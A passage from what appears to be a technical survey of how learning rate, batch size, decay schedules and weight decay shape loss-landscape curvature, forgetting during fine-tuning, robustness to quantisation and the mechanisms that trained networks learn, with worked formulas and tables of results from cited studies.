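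Sharpness was very low at the starting weights, jumped after the first step and then fell steeply. In the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, sharpness rose until it reached the stability limit. Zhou and colleagues use the early fall in sharpness to explain why language models need warm-up. When they cut warm-up to 16 steps, the loss stalled around the end of warm-up at every peak learning rate they tried, from about 0.0005 to 0.008, and higher rates produced larger spikes.

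A bound on the progress of a single step helps to explain the stalling. Let M be the matrix with which the optimiser rescales the slope, and suppose that the preconditioned sharpness stays at or below Λ during the step. Without noise or momentum, the loss then falls by at least

η(1 − ½ηΛ) · ∇LᵀM∇L.

This guaranteed progress is greatest when η is half the stability limit of 2/Λ. It falls to about a fifth of that maximum at 95 per cent of the limit, and to zero at the limit.

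The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate, up to 1,024 steps at a rate of about 0.004, and did not change when the rate doubled again. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, and under Adam these can change differently from the preconditioned sharpness. The spikes also appeared with Muon, so they are not specific to AdamW.

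### Wider regions or lower loss

Later in training, the shape of the region depended on the batch size. Zhou and colleagues trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps at each of five batch sizes, with the same learning rate. They then moved the final weights along a random direction and plotted the loss. As batch size decreased, the loss at the final weights was higher but rose more slowly on either side.

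These runs all took the same number of steps, but those with the largest batches trained on about 160 billion tokens and those with the smallest on about 10 billion. Small batches lowered the loss faster per token. The difference in width may also be partly due to the amount of training text, since in other experiments, curvature grew as pretraining continued. A slice along a random direction reflects average curvature rather than sharpness, and its distances are absolute.

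Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off with what they call the depth-flatness theorem. They approximate training by the equation

dθ = −M∇L dt + √(2τ) · M^½ dW,

where W is a random walk and the temperature τ is proportional to η/B. After unlimited time, the probability of finding the weights in basin i is proportional to exp(−Fᵢ/τ), with

Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (τ/2) · ln det Hᵢ.

Lᵢ is the lowest loss in the basin and Hᵢ is the Hessian there. This expression is the free energy from the gradient-noise account, so large batches favour deep basins and small batches favour flat ones. M does not appear in it, which would mean an adaptive optimiser favours the same basins as plain SGD.

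That conclusion depends on a strong assumption about the noise. If Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients, the theorem requires MΣ to be proportional to the identity matrix. The optimiser would therefore have to divide each weight's gradient by its variance, whereas Adam divides by something closer to its standard deviation. The theorem also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction at each minimum, although large networks have many flat directions. It describes where the weights would be after unlimited time, not after one pass through the data.

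Zhou and colleagues call the effect "basin selection", but they did not look for loss barriers between the small-batch and large-batch models. They found a difference in width and depth, which could also exist between two models in the same connected low-loss region.

### Increasing the batch size late

According to the theorem, flatness matters little while the loss is still high, so large batches are wasted early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested this by starting with batches of 0.49 million tokens and doubling or quadrupling the batch size at different points in training. Runs with the same final batch size eventually followed the same curve of loss against training steps, regardless of when the batch size increased. Increasing it early therefore used more tokens to reach the same loss. For a fixed number of tokens, later increases gave a lower final loss.

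They then quadrupled the batch size whenever progress slowed. A run that built up to a batch size of 7.8 million tokens ended with nearly the same loss as one that used that size throughout, after training on about a quarter as much text. The saving may be smaller in ordinary practice, where the learning rate is lowered during training, because neither run did this. In a separate comparison, multiplying the batch size by 16 had almost the same effect on the loss as dividing the learning rate by 16.

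Changing both by a factor of four also gave the same curve, but lowering only the learning rate by a factor of four did not. These results support η/B as the relevant quantity. They are a little surprising for AdamW, because theory predicts a dependence on η/√B when noise dominates the gradients. In that case, making the batch 16 times larger should have the same effect as making the learning rate four times lower. Noise may no longer have dominated at batches of half a million tokens.

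The idea that noise selects a basin seems to conflict with the single-pass experiments of Vyas and colleagues, in which noise only made a run fluctuate around the path of large-batch training. Vyas and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that loss curves merge after a switch to larger batches, so their measurements agree more than their interpretations do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain the merging.

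### The river valley

The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant after warm-up and lowers it only near the end of training, when the loss drops quickly. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simple model that compares the loss landscape to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as exploring along the valley floor at a constant learning rate, then moving towards the valley's centre as the rate falls.

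A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

L(x, y) = ½hx² − cy.

Here x is the position across the valley and y is the position along the river. Each SGD step moves the weights downstream by ηc, which lowers the loss by ηc². Gradient noise of variance v/B across the valley keeps the loss above the valley floor by about ηv/(4B) on average, if ηh is small.

Suppose this extra height is 0.16. If the batch becomes 16 times larger, the height soon falls to 0.01, so the loss drops by 0.15 even though the run moves downstream no faster than before. The position along the river depends only on the learning rate and the number of steps. Runs that increase the batch at different times are therefore equally far downstream after the same number of steps, and their loss curves merge.

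Dividing the learning rate by 16 removes as much height as multiplying the batch size by 16. The lower learning rate makes each step a sixteenth as long, while the larger batch allows a sixteenth as many steps for the same text, so progress per token is equal. Both changes slow progress downstream, so they should come late in training.

In this formula the curvature h is the same everywhere, so lowering the learning rate cannot change the width of the valley. Real valleys presumably vary in width. A high learning rate can keep the weights out of narrow stretches, because noise pushes them towards flatter places and because the curvature there can exceed the stability limit. Once the rate falls, the weights can enter those stretches. Decay would then both lower the loss and raise the curvature.

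### Longer pretraining and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of data tends to damage its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can worsen this forgetting, so that a later checkpoint may be better than an earlier one before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. They called this catastrophic overtraining and attributed it to the model becoming more sensitive to changes in its weights, but the cause of that sensitivity remained unclear.

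Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate is responsible at both stages. They first studied fine-tuning alone, using four models with a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each on helpful and harmless assistant replies at several constant learning rates, until it began to overfit. They measured general ability by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

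All the models lost some general ability, and at the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher learning rates lost more. The comparison uses loss on the training examples, so it shows how the solutions differ but not which learning rate works best on new instructions.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal representations had shifted. For a given layer, they found the k directions in which the activations vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average angle between the two sets:

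(1/k) · Σ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ).

The rows of each Q are the k directions, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the product. For example, if k is 2 and fine-tuning leaves one direction unchanged but tilts the other by 60 degrees out of the original plane, the average angle is 30 degrees. At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates again produced larger angles.

To find out why, they evaluated the model at points along each of the first 100 steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell more slowly towards the end. Longer steps therefore cause more drift for the same improvement.

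A quadratic loss shows how large the difference can be. Where the fine-tuning loss has slope g and curvature h, one step covers a distance ηg and lowers the loss by ηg²(1 − ½ηh). The distance per unit of improvement is

1 / [g(1 − ½ηh)].

For gradient g, learning rate η and curvature h, the distance the weights move per unit of loss reduction is 1.1/g when ηh is 0.2 and 5/g when ηh is 1.6. The longer step therefore moves the weights 4.5 times as far for the same reduction in loss. Because this distance depends on the learning rate and curvature only through their product, starting from a sharper model has the same effect as using a higher rate. Rofin and colleagues found this pattern when they held the fine-tuning rate constant and started from later checkpoints, which were sharper by their measure.

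The same forgetting occurred in a small linear model in which every coefficient is the product of two weights. The model had learned some coefficients in pretraining that the fine-tuning task did not need. Fine-tuning with small steps mostly preserved these coefficients, while larger steps erased more of them, even though all the runs fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly.

### Does decay cause the sensitivity?

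Rofin and colleagues then asked why later checkpoints are sharper. Calculating the largest Hessian eigenvalue took too much computation for their models, so they estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. They tested checkpoints from five models, including SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. In these two models, the sharpness estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell.

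Forgetting followed the same timing in SmolLM3. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned a series of its checkpoints for 500 steps each, both the loss of general ability and the shift in representations increased suddenly at the point where the pretraining learning rate had begun to fall. A gradual effect of seeing more text would not produce such a jump.

However, their direct test did not confirm that decay was the cause. They continued pretraining a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. The noise-based measure followed a similar course in both runs, falling slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different text collection disturbed it. Either explanation is possible, but this study shows only a correlation between decay and sharpness.

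### Pretraining without decay

Yano and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by pretraining their own models under different learning-rate schedules. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and the peak learning rate was always 0.0003. One schedule held that rate to the end, while the others lowered it to zero or to a tenth of the peak. Some models also went through mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected higher-quality text.

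They fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset, trying eight learning rates for each. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. The fine-tuned score is an average over benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, plus reasoning and mathematics for the mid-trained models.

| Model and training text | Loss before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
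|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion weights, with mid-training | 0.062 higher | 0.8 points higher |
| 8 billion weights, with mid-training | 0.102 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion in mid-training | 0.055 higher | 1.4 points higher |

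The gains are small, and the smallest could easily be chance. But the constant rate did better in all six comparisons, even though it was compared with the best of several alternatives. A model that looked clearly worse after pretraining was at least as good after fine-tuning.

Yano and colleagues estimated that the trace of the Hessian in the 1-billion-weight model was two to three times higher after learning-rate decay than without it. Smaller weights probably account for little of this increase. With their learning rate, a weight decay of 0.1 and a decay phase of 20,000 steps, the balance between weight growth and shrinkage implies that the squared length of scale-invariant weights would fall by less than a fifth, which would raise the trace by only about 20 per cent.

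Across the seven schedules, a higher trace was associated with a lower score after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). Seven points are too few to tell whether curvature itself affects the score or merely reflects the schedule.

### Sharpness-aware pretraining

A stronger test would lower the curvature by other means. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the method of Foret and colleagues. They begin from an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, that loss rises by about

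½‖Δ‖² · κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

The damage thus depends on the distance moved and on κ, the curvature along the direction of the move. The largest eigenvalue matters only if fine-tuning moves the weights along its eigenvector.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. They compared models at equal fine-tuning loss. In the 60-million-weight model, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but only 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text. It also held when the models had equal pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply acting like a shorter pretraining run.

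Ordinary learning-rate choices had similar effects. Raising the peak rate reduced forgetting up to 0.003, the highest rate tried and ten times the best rate for pretraining loss. Shortening the decay also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 per cent, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

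Because SAM requires much more computation, Watts and colleagues also tried using it only while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit for about 10 per cent more computation. They then used SAM to train the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 for a final 50 billion tokens, after its developers had trained it on 4 trillion.

| Later change to the model | Reduction in lost benchmark performance with SAM |
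|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 40% |

Before these changes, the SAM model scored slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. The paper's results section reports less forgetting on all four fine-tuning datasets, but its conclusion excludes the fourth, a music dataset, from this claim.

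Measurements in the 60-million-weight model support the proposed mechanism. The curvature κ along the fine-tuning direction rose with the amount of pretraining text, and both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered it. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage and fitted less well after long pretraining, so it is better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

These results also complicate the claim that learning-rate decay alone causes overtraining. The runs of different lengths all used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so their final rates do not explain why longer runs were more sensitive. Longer runs spend more steps at each low rate, which gives the weights more time to move into narrow regions, so the time spent at low rates may matter as much as how far the rate falls.

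### Rounding the weights

Quantisation, a form of compression, provides another test because it changes the weights without further training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, often three or four instead of 16. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion weights and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They measured the relative increase in loss, so a rise from 2.5 to 2.6 counts as 4 per cent.

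In SmolLM3, this error stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the rate began to fall, the error rose sharply while the original model's loss improved. In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose gradually during a slow cosine decay and much more steeply during a short final decay.

Earlier studies attributed the error to the amount of training text. To separate the two explanations, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model at a constant learning rate and lowered it after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The error after decay was about the same each time. In a smaller model, the error still grew with more text, but more slowly than under a cosine schedule, so the amount of text may have some effect of its own.

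Higher peak learning rates reduced the error from quantisation. Models trained at 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar loss, but quantisation raised the loss less in the model trained at 0.003. At higher rates, quantisation moved the weights further, but the low-loss region was wide enough that the loss still rose less. Higher weight decay also reduced the error, though by less than a higher learning rate did.

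The curvature measurements fit this explanation. While the learning rate was constant, only the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose, and only early on. When the learning rate fell, the 25 largest eigenvalues all rose, and the trace increased at the same time as the quantisation error. Because rounding errors are spread over many directions, a change in curvature across all the steep directions should matter more for them than a change in the steepest one alone.

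Averaging the weights of checkpoints can replace some of the learning-rate decay. In the 160-million-parameter model, an average of checkpoints from the constant-rate phase had a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed, but a lower loss than any of them after quantisation to three bits. In the river-valley picture, averaging cancels much of the sideways jitter without moving training into a narrower stretch of the valley.

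### Why a high rate helps before fine-tuning and harms during it

The approximation ½‖Δ‖²κ separates the two effects. A higher learning rate late in pretraining lowers κ, the curvature of the pretraining loss along the later change. A higher learning rate in fine-tuning increases ‖Δ‖, the distance moved. It may also lead to a flatter region of the fine-tuning loss, but this flatness does not protect what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP at high learning rates produced flatter solutions that did worse on unfamiliar images.

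The same formula explains how a model that starts with a higher pretraining loss than another can have the lower pretraining loss after fine-tuning. In this invented example, decay lowers the pretraining loss by 0.07 but raises κ from 0.02 to 0.05. The table gives each model's pretraining loss after fine-tuning, relative to that of the undecayed model before fine-tuning.

| Distance moved | Model without decay | Model with decay |
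|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.045 |
| 2 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.09 | +0.155 |

Learning-rate decay helps if the model is left unchanged or fine-tuning changes its weights only slightly, but not if fine-tuning changes them a lot. A low learning rate during fine-tuning should therefore reduce the harm from decay, so Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that does not reduce performance on the new task.

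It is less clear whether flat models are better at learning the new task or only at keeping what they already know. Yano and colleagues describe flatter models as more adaptable, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker both to learn and to forget. They may disagree partly because the benchmarks that Yano and colleagues used after fine-tuning include general knowledge from pretraining, so a model can score well by forgetting less.

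### Proxies and untested sizes

Few of these studies report the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, and none reports it for a model with a billion or more weights.

| Study | What it measured | Largest model measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, early training | Largest Hessian eigenvalues | 530 million weights |
| Zhou and colleagues, late training | Loss along a random direction (proxy) | 170 million |
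| Rofin and colleagues | Change in predictions under random noise (proxy) | 8 billion |
| Yano and colleagues | Estimated trace of the Hessian | 1 billion |
| Watts and colleagues | Curvature along the fine-tuning direction | 60 million |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | Estimated largest eigenvalues and trace | 160 million |

Rofin and colleagues compared their proxy with the largest eigenvalue only in a model with 14 million weights, where the two rose and fell together. For small noise, the proxy reflects average curvature, so it is closer to a trace than to the largest eigenvalue. The evidence therefore more strongly supports the finding that decay makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights than the claim that the model's sharpness follows the 2/η limit of the edge of stability.

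The controlled comparisons of pretraining schedules cover models of up to 8 billion weights. The largest models in these studies have 32 billion weights, and their quantisation results come from a single developer's schedule. None of the studies tests how the pretraining learning rate affects later reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs and may move the weights in different directions from fine-tuning.

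There is also little evidence about connected families, because none of these studies searched for barriers between models pretrained at different rates, though the averaging results give partial evidence. Averages of checkpoints from one constant-rate run had lower loss than the individual checkpoints, so a high learning rate did not put a barrier between them. For three of the OLMo 2 models, the developers averaged copies whose final decay used different selections of text. Quantisation degraded the averages less than it degraded any single copy, which suggests that those copies also stayed in one basin.

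## What this means for interpreting trained networks

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers by tracing which features of the input it uses and which units process them. A study usually examines one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from a single run. If another learning rate or random seed would have produced a network that works differently, the findings may not apply to other networks trained on the same task. Low-loss paths pass through networks that make different predictions, so two networks with the same loss may not share a mechanism. It is less clear whether separate basins contain different mechanisms, and whether the training settings influence which one a network learns.

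### Text classifiers with different shortcuts

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. The copies were fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a classifier that relies on shared words will predict that it does. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains many such pairs.

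The networks fell into two basins when grouped by the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line connecting each pair.

| Test | Larger group (88 networks) | Smaller group (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% correct | 83.9% correct |
| Misleading pairs with shared words | 30.1% correct | 9.6% correct |

The groups are almost equally accurate on ordinary data but differ threefold on the misleading pairs. Even the larger group got 70 per cent of those pairs wrong, so it had not learned to ignore word overlap. It was also more prone to another shortcut, accepting any sentence that appears as a grammatical unit inside the first one. By that rule, "the match ended" follows from "if it rained, the match ended". The larger group seems to have used grammar more, though not always correctly.

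The other two tasks gave weaker evidence. Among 100 networks that judged whether two questions had the same meaning, the two groups scored 43.6 and 42.4 on reordered questions, and scores on ordinary questions separated them more clearly. Among 48 networks that judged whether sentences were grammatical, only one lay outside the main basin, and it did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

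Matching the networks' units did not remove the barriers on MNLI, although a better matching might. Low-loss curves did join the two groups, so both belong to one connected set of solutions. During fine-tuning on the question task, networks near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre, while some near the boundary moved into the larger group. This pattern fits the early-commitment account.

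Juneja and colleagues kept the learning rate, batch size and weight decay fixed within each task, so their results show that chance can change which shortcut a network uses, but they did not test the effect of those settings. The separate groups largely disappeared when they trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on the misleading pairs and formed no clear groups.

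### Planted cues and the fine-tuning rate

In natural datasets, it is hard to know which cues a network could have used. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, avoided this problem by adding their own cues. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the image's class. A network could then classify the image by finding the box and ignoring the object. They said two networks had similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box, did not affect either network's loss.

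A ResNet-18 trained with boxes and one trained without them had different mechanisms by this definition. The straight line between them crossed a barrier of high loss, even after their hidden units were matched, but a simple curve avoided it. Networks along that curve stayed accurate on the kind of images used to find it, but not on images with the box moved or the object replaced. A low-loss path can therefore connect networks with different mechanisms without preserving either mechanism along the way.

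Lubana and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate directly by taking networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuning them on images without boxes, using several initial learning rates. With a high rate, the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box and a barrier separated it from the original. With a low or medium rate, it usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still used the box. The exception was a network whose training images all had a correctly placed box. It had learned nothing useful about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change its mechanism even at a low rate.

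In a second experiment, 80 per cent of the original networks' training images had a correct box, and the fine-tuning set contained only 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds. In the last row, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates.

| Test images | Fine-tuned at 0.001 | Fine-tuned at 0.01 | Special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 69.9% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
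| Box in the correct place | 98.4% | 97.7% | 70.0% |
| Box in a random place | 15.7% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| Correct box, object replaced | 90.9% | 63.6% | 9.7% |

The two ordinary fine-tuning rates gave similar accuracy on images without boxes, but the higher rate more than doubled accuracy when the box was misleading. Anyone who tested only images without boxes would miss this difference. Neither rate removed the network's reliance on boxes. Even higher rates did, but they often led to poor accuracy on images without boxes because the network had lost much of what it had learned before.

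The special method added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One created a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and the other made the network's internal representations similar for images with and without boxes. On a CIFAR-100 version of the task, removing the barrier term raised the last row's figure from 28 to 95 per cent, so creating a barrier helped to change the mechanism. On CIFAR-10, removing the barrier term raised the figure from 10 to 24 per cent, while removing the other term left it at 10, so the barrier term alone was enough to lower it to 10 per cent.

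### Barriers as evidence of mechanism

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks are not linearly connected, after allowing for symmetries of the architecture, they have different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. In that case, the loss is zero along the whole straight line between the two networks' weights only if corresponding units are active on the same training examples.

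For larger networks, the conjecture is hard to use because a search may miss the right symmetry. The deep linear networks that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with Adam computed nearly the same function but had large barriers between them. In a linear network, any invertible matrix followed by its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the output. The conjecture is consistent with this example only if all such changes count as symmetries, and matching units one by one does not account for all of them.

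The absence of a barrier is also weak evidence that two networks use the same cues. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that x₁, x₂ and the correct answer are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, although the first model uses only x₁ and the second only x₂. Every weighted average of the two also fits perfectly, so there is no barrier between them, yet their predictions differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Linear connectivity can suggest which networks to compare, but finding out which cue each network uses requires a test in which the cues differ.

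### Large steps and sparse features

The learning rate can also change how a network represents its input without a planted cue. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* measures the share of a layer's units that are active on a typical training image, counting units that respond almost identically as one. In a late layer of a DenseNet, an image classifier with about 100 layers, this share was typically 50 to 60 per cent after training with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with large steps. The runs used no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on the weights cannot explain the difference. On CIFAR-100 without momentum or data augmentation, test error was about 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones.

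The proposed explanation is that large steps keep the training loss above a certain level, so gradients continue to differ between examples, which makes the updates noisy. This noise multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, which tends to shrink any weight that the data does not constrain. For example, suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average weight over many runs stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original weight, so in a typical run the weight shrinks towards zero.

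In a simple model where each coefficient is a product of two weights, neither full-batch gradient descent with large steps nor SGD with small steps generally found the sparsest solution, so finding it in that model seems to require both stochastic gradients and large steps. For deep networks this explanation remains a conjecture, and the paper leaves open whether sparser features cause the lower test error. The measurement matters for interpretability either way, since two networks that differ only in learning-rate schedule could differ several-fold in the number of units involved in recognising an object.

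### Learning rate and misleading cues

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) is the most direct study of how training settings affect which cues a network uses. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied the learning rate on datasets where an easy feature usually indicates the right answer. In one dataset, each image shows two handwritten digits. The dim digit on the left determines the correct answer, and the brighter one on the right matches it in 97.5 per cent of training images. The match no longer holds in test images, so a network that has learned to read the bright digit does badly.

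Higher learning rates gave better accuracy on such tests across several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The researchers estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, and found that networks trained at higher learning rates responded more to the reliable feature and less to the misleading one. These networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed units. Other settings and regularisers produced all of these effects together less consistently.

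Barsbey and colleagues attribute the result partly to confident mistakes on the few training images where the cue is wrong. A two-class calculation shows why these mistakes could matter. With the usual classification loss, the slope of an example's loss with respect to the network's output is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class. If the network follows the cue and gives the indicated class a probability of 0.6, the misleading 2.5 per cent of examples contribute about 4 per cent of the total slope. If it gives that class a probability of 0.999, they contribute about 96 per cent, because the other examples have almost no slope left. Training then pushes the network strongly towards a feature that also works for the exceptions. Runs at low learning rates can also become confident, so this calculation alone does not explain the advantage of high rates.

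The finding also seems to conflict with the theory that high initial learning rates favour simple patterns, since here the simple pattern is the misleading one. A high rate may make it harder to memorise the exceptions one at a time, which would leave the reliable feature as the only way to fit them. Whether a high rate helps depends on whether the features it disturbs are useful, so the benefit may not carry over to fine-tuning, where high rates damaged CLIP's useful features and caused more drift in language models' representations.

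### Two algorithms for one sum

The studies above examine which inputs a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead examined the algorithm a network learns. They trained small transformers to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 59. A clock face does the same with 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda and colleagues had found that a transformer can solve this task by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles.

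In this "Clock" algorithm, the score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes, can carry out this multiplication.

When the researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs always contributed equally, the network learned a different method, which they named "Pizza". It averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle and uses the direction of the midpoint to find the answer. The score becomes

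|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor reveals the method because it depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.87 for 3 and 5 but zero for 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The network uses several circles with different spacings, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. A Pizza network was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

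Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention learned Pizza and those with strong attention learned Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. All the networks in this comparison answered every validation example correctly, so their accuracy could not be used to tell which algorithm they had learned. Many runs learned neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers on circles at all, and at most 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

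This is clear evidence that small changes in set-up can change the algorithm a network learns. However, the changes were to attention strength, width and depth, which are properties of the architecture, so this does not show that changing the learning rate, batch size or weight decay would do the same.

How different two algorithms look also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number below 15. In a Pizza network, one group of units responded to numbers about four apart, and other groups had other spacings. Each group narrows down the answer, and together they identify it. A claim at this level may hold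 across more training recipes than a claim about how particular units combine their inputs.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Modular addition is also a standard example of delayed generalisation, or grokking. A network first memorises the sums in its training set and learns to answer new ones only much later. A common explanation is that weight decay gradually favours the general rule because the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

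Suppose, as an invented example, that memorising each sum adds 4 to the squared length of the weights, while a general rule adds 150 however many sums there are. Memorising 30 training sums adds 120, which is less than the rule adds, but memorising 100 adds 400, which is more. Once the network has both mechanisms and the training loss is near zero, fitting the data no longer depends on the redundant memorising weights, and weight decay removes them.

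Weight decay takes time to remove redundant weights. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves about every 690 steps. With a coefficient of 0.1, halving takes ten times as long. After 2,000 steps, 14 per cent of the redundant weight would remain with the higher coefficient and 82 per cent with the lower. Two studies of the same task could therefore reach different conclusions just because they examined checkpoints from different stages of this process.

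Zhong and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their Pizza networks. Some circles remained visible in the representation of the numbers but had little influence on the answer, and by themselves gave an accuracy of only 17 per cent. The researchers conjecture that the network used these circles early on and that weight decay later pruned the connections that relied on them. Their main experiments varied the architecture, so they did not test this conjecture. Weight decay may not be the only cause of the delay. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* attributes it to gradient noise, which would make the learning rate and batch size matter as well.

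### What the local learning coefficient adds

The sharpness of a low-loss region does not seem to reveal the mechanism a network has learned, though it is easier to measure. Among the MNLI classifiers, sharpness predicted reliance on word overlap poorly, while basin membership predicted it much better. Wen and colleagues also constructed two equally flat networks, one that memorised its training examples and one that had learned the general rule.

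Singular learning theory offers another measure of shape. It is a branch of statistics that deals with models in which some changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged, as happens in neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts its central quantity to individual trained networks. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks, this volume usually falls in proportion to a power of c,

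V(c) ~ c^λ,

and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the coefficient as the exponent λ (not the weight decay coefficient). A lower value means that more low-loss volume remains close to the minimum. Two losses with a single weight show what the Hessian can miss:

L = w⁴: the loss is within c when |w| ≤ c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

L = w⁶: the loss is within c when |w| ≤ c^(1/6), so λ = 1/6.

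The second derivative is zero at w = 0 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the Hessian there. But when c is one trillionth, the low-loss range is ten times as wide in the second case.

The coefficient also doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves. For an ordinary bowl with loss ½hw², it is ½ whatever the curvature h. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², it is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is about fifty times sharper. The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to the coefficient, but the coefficient can't be used to detect a change in the basin's width that leaves the exponent the same.

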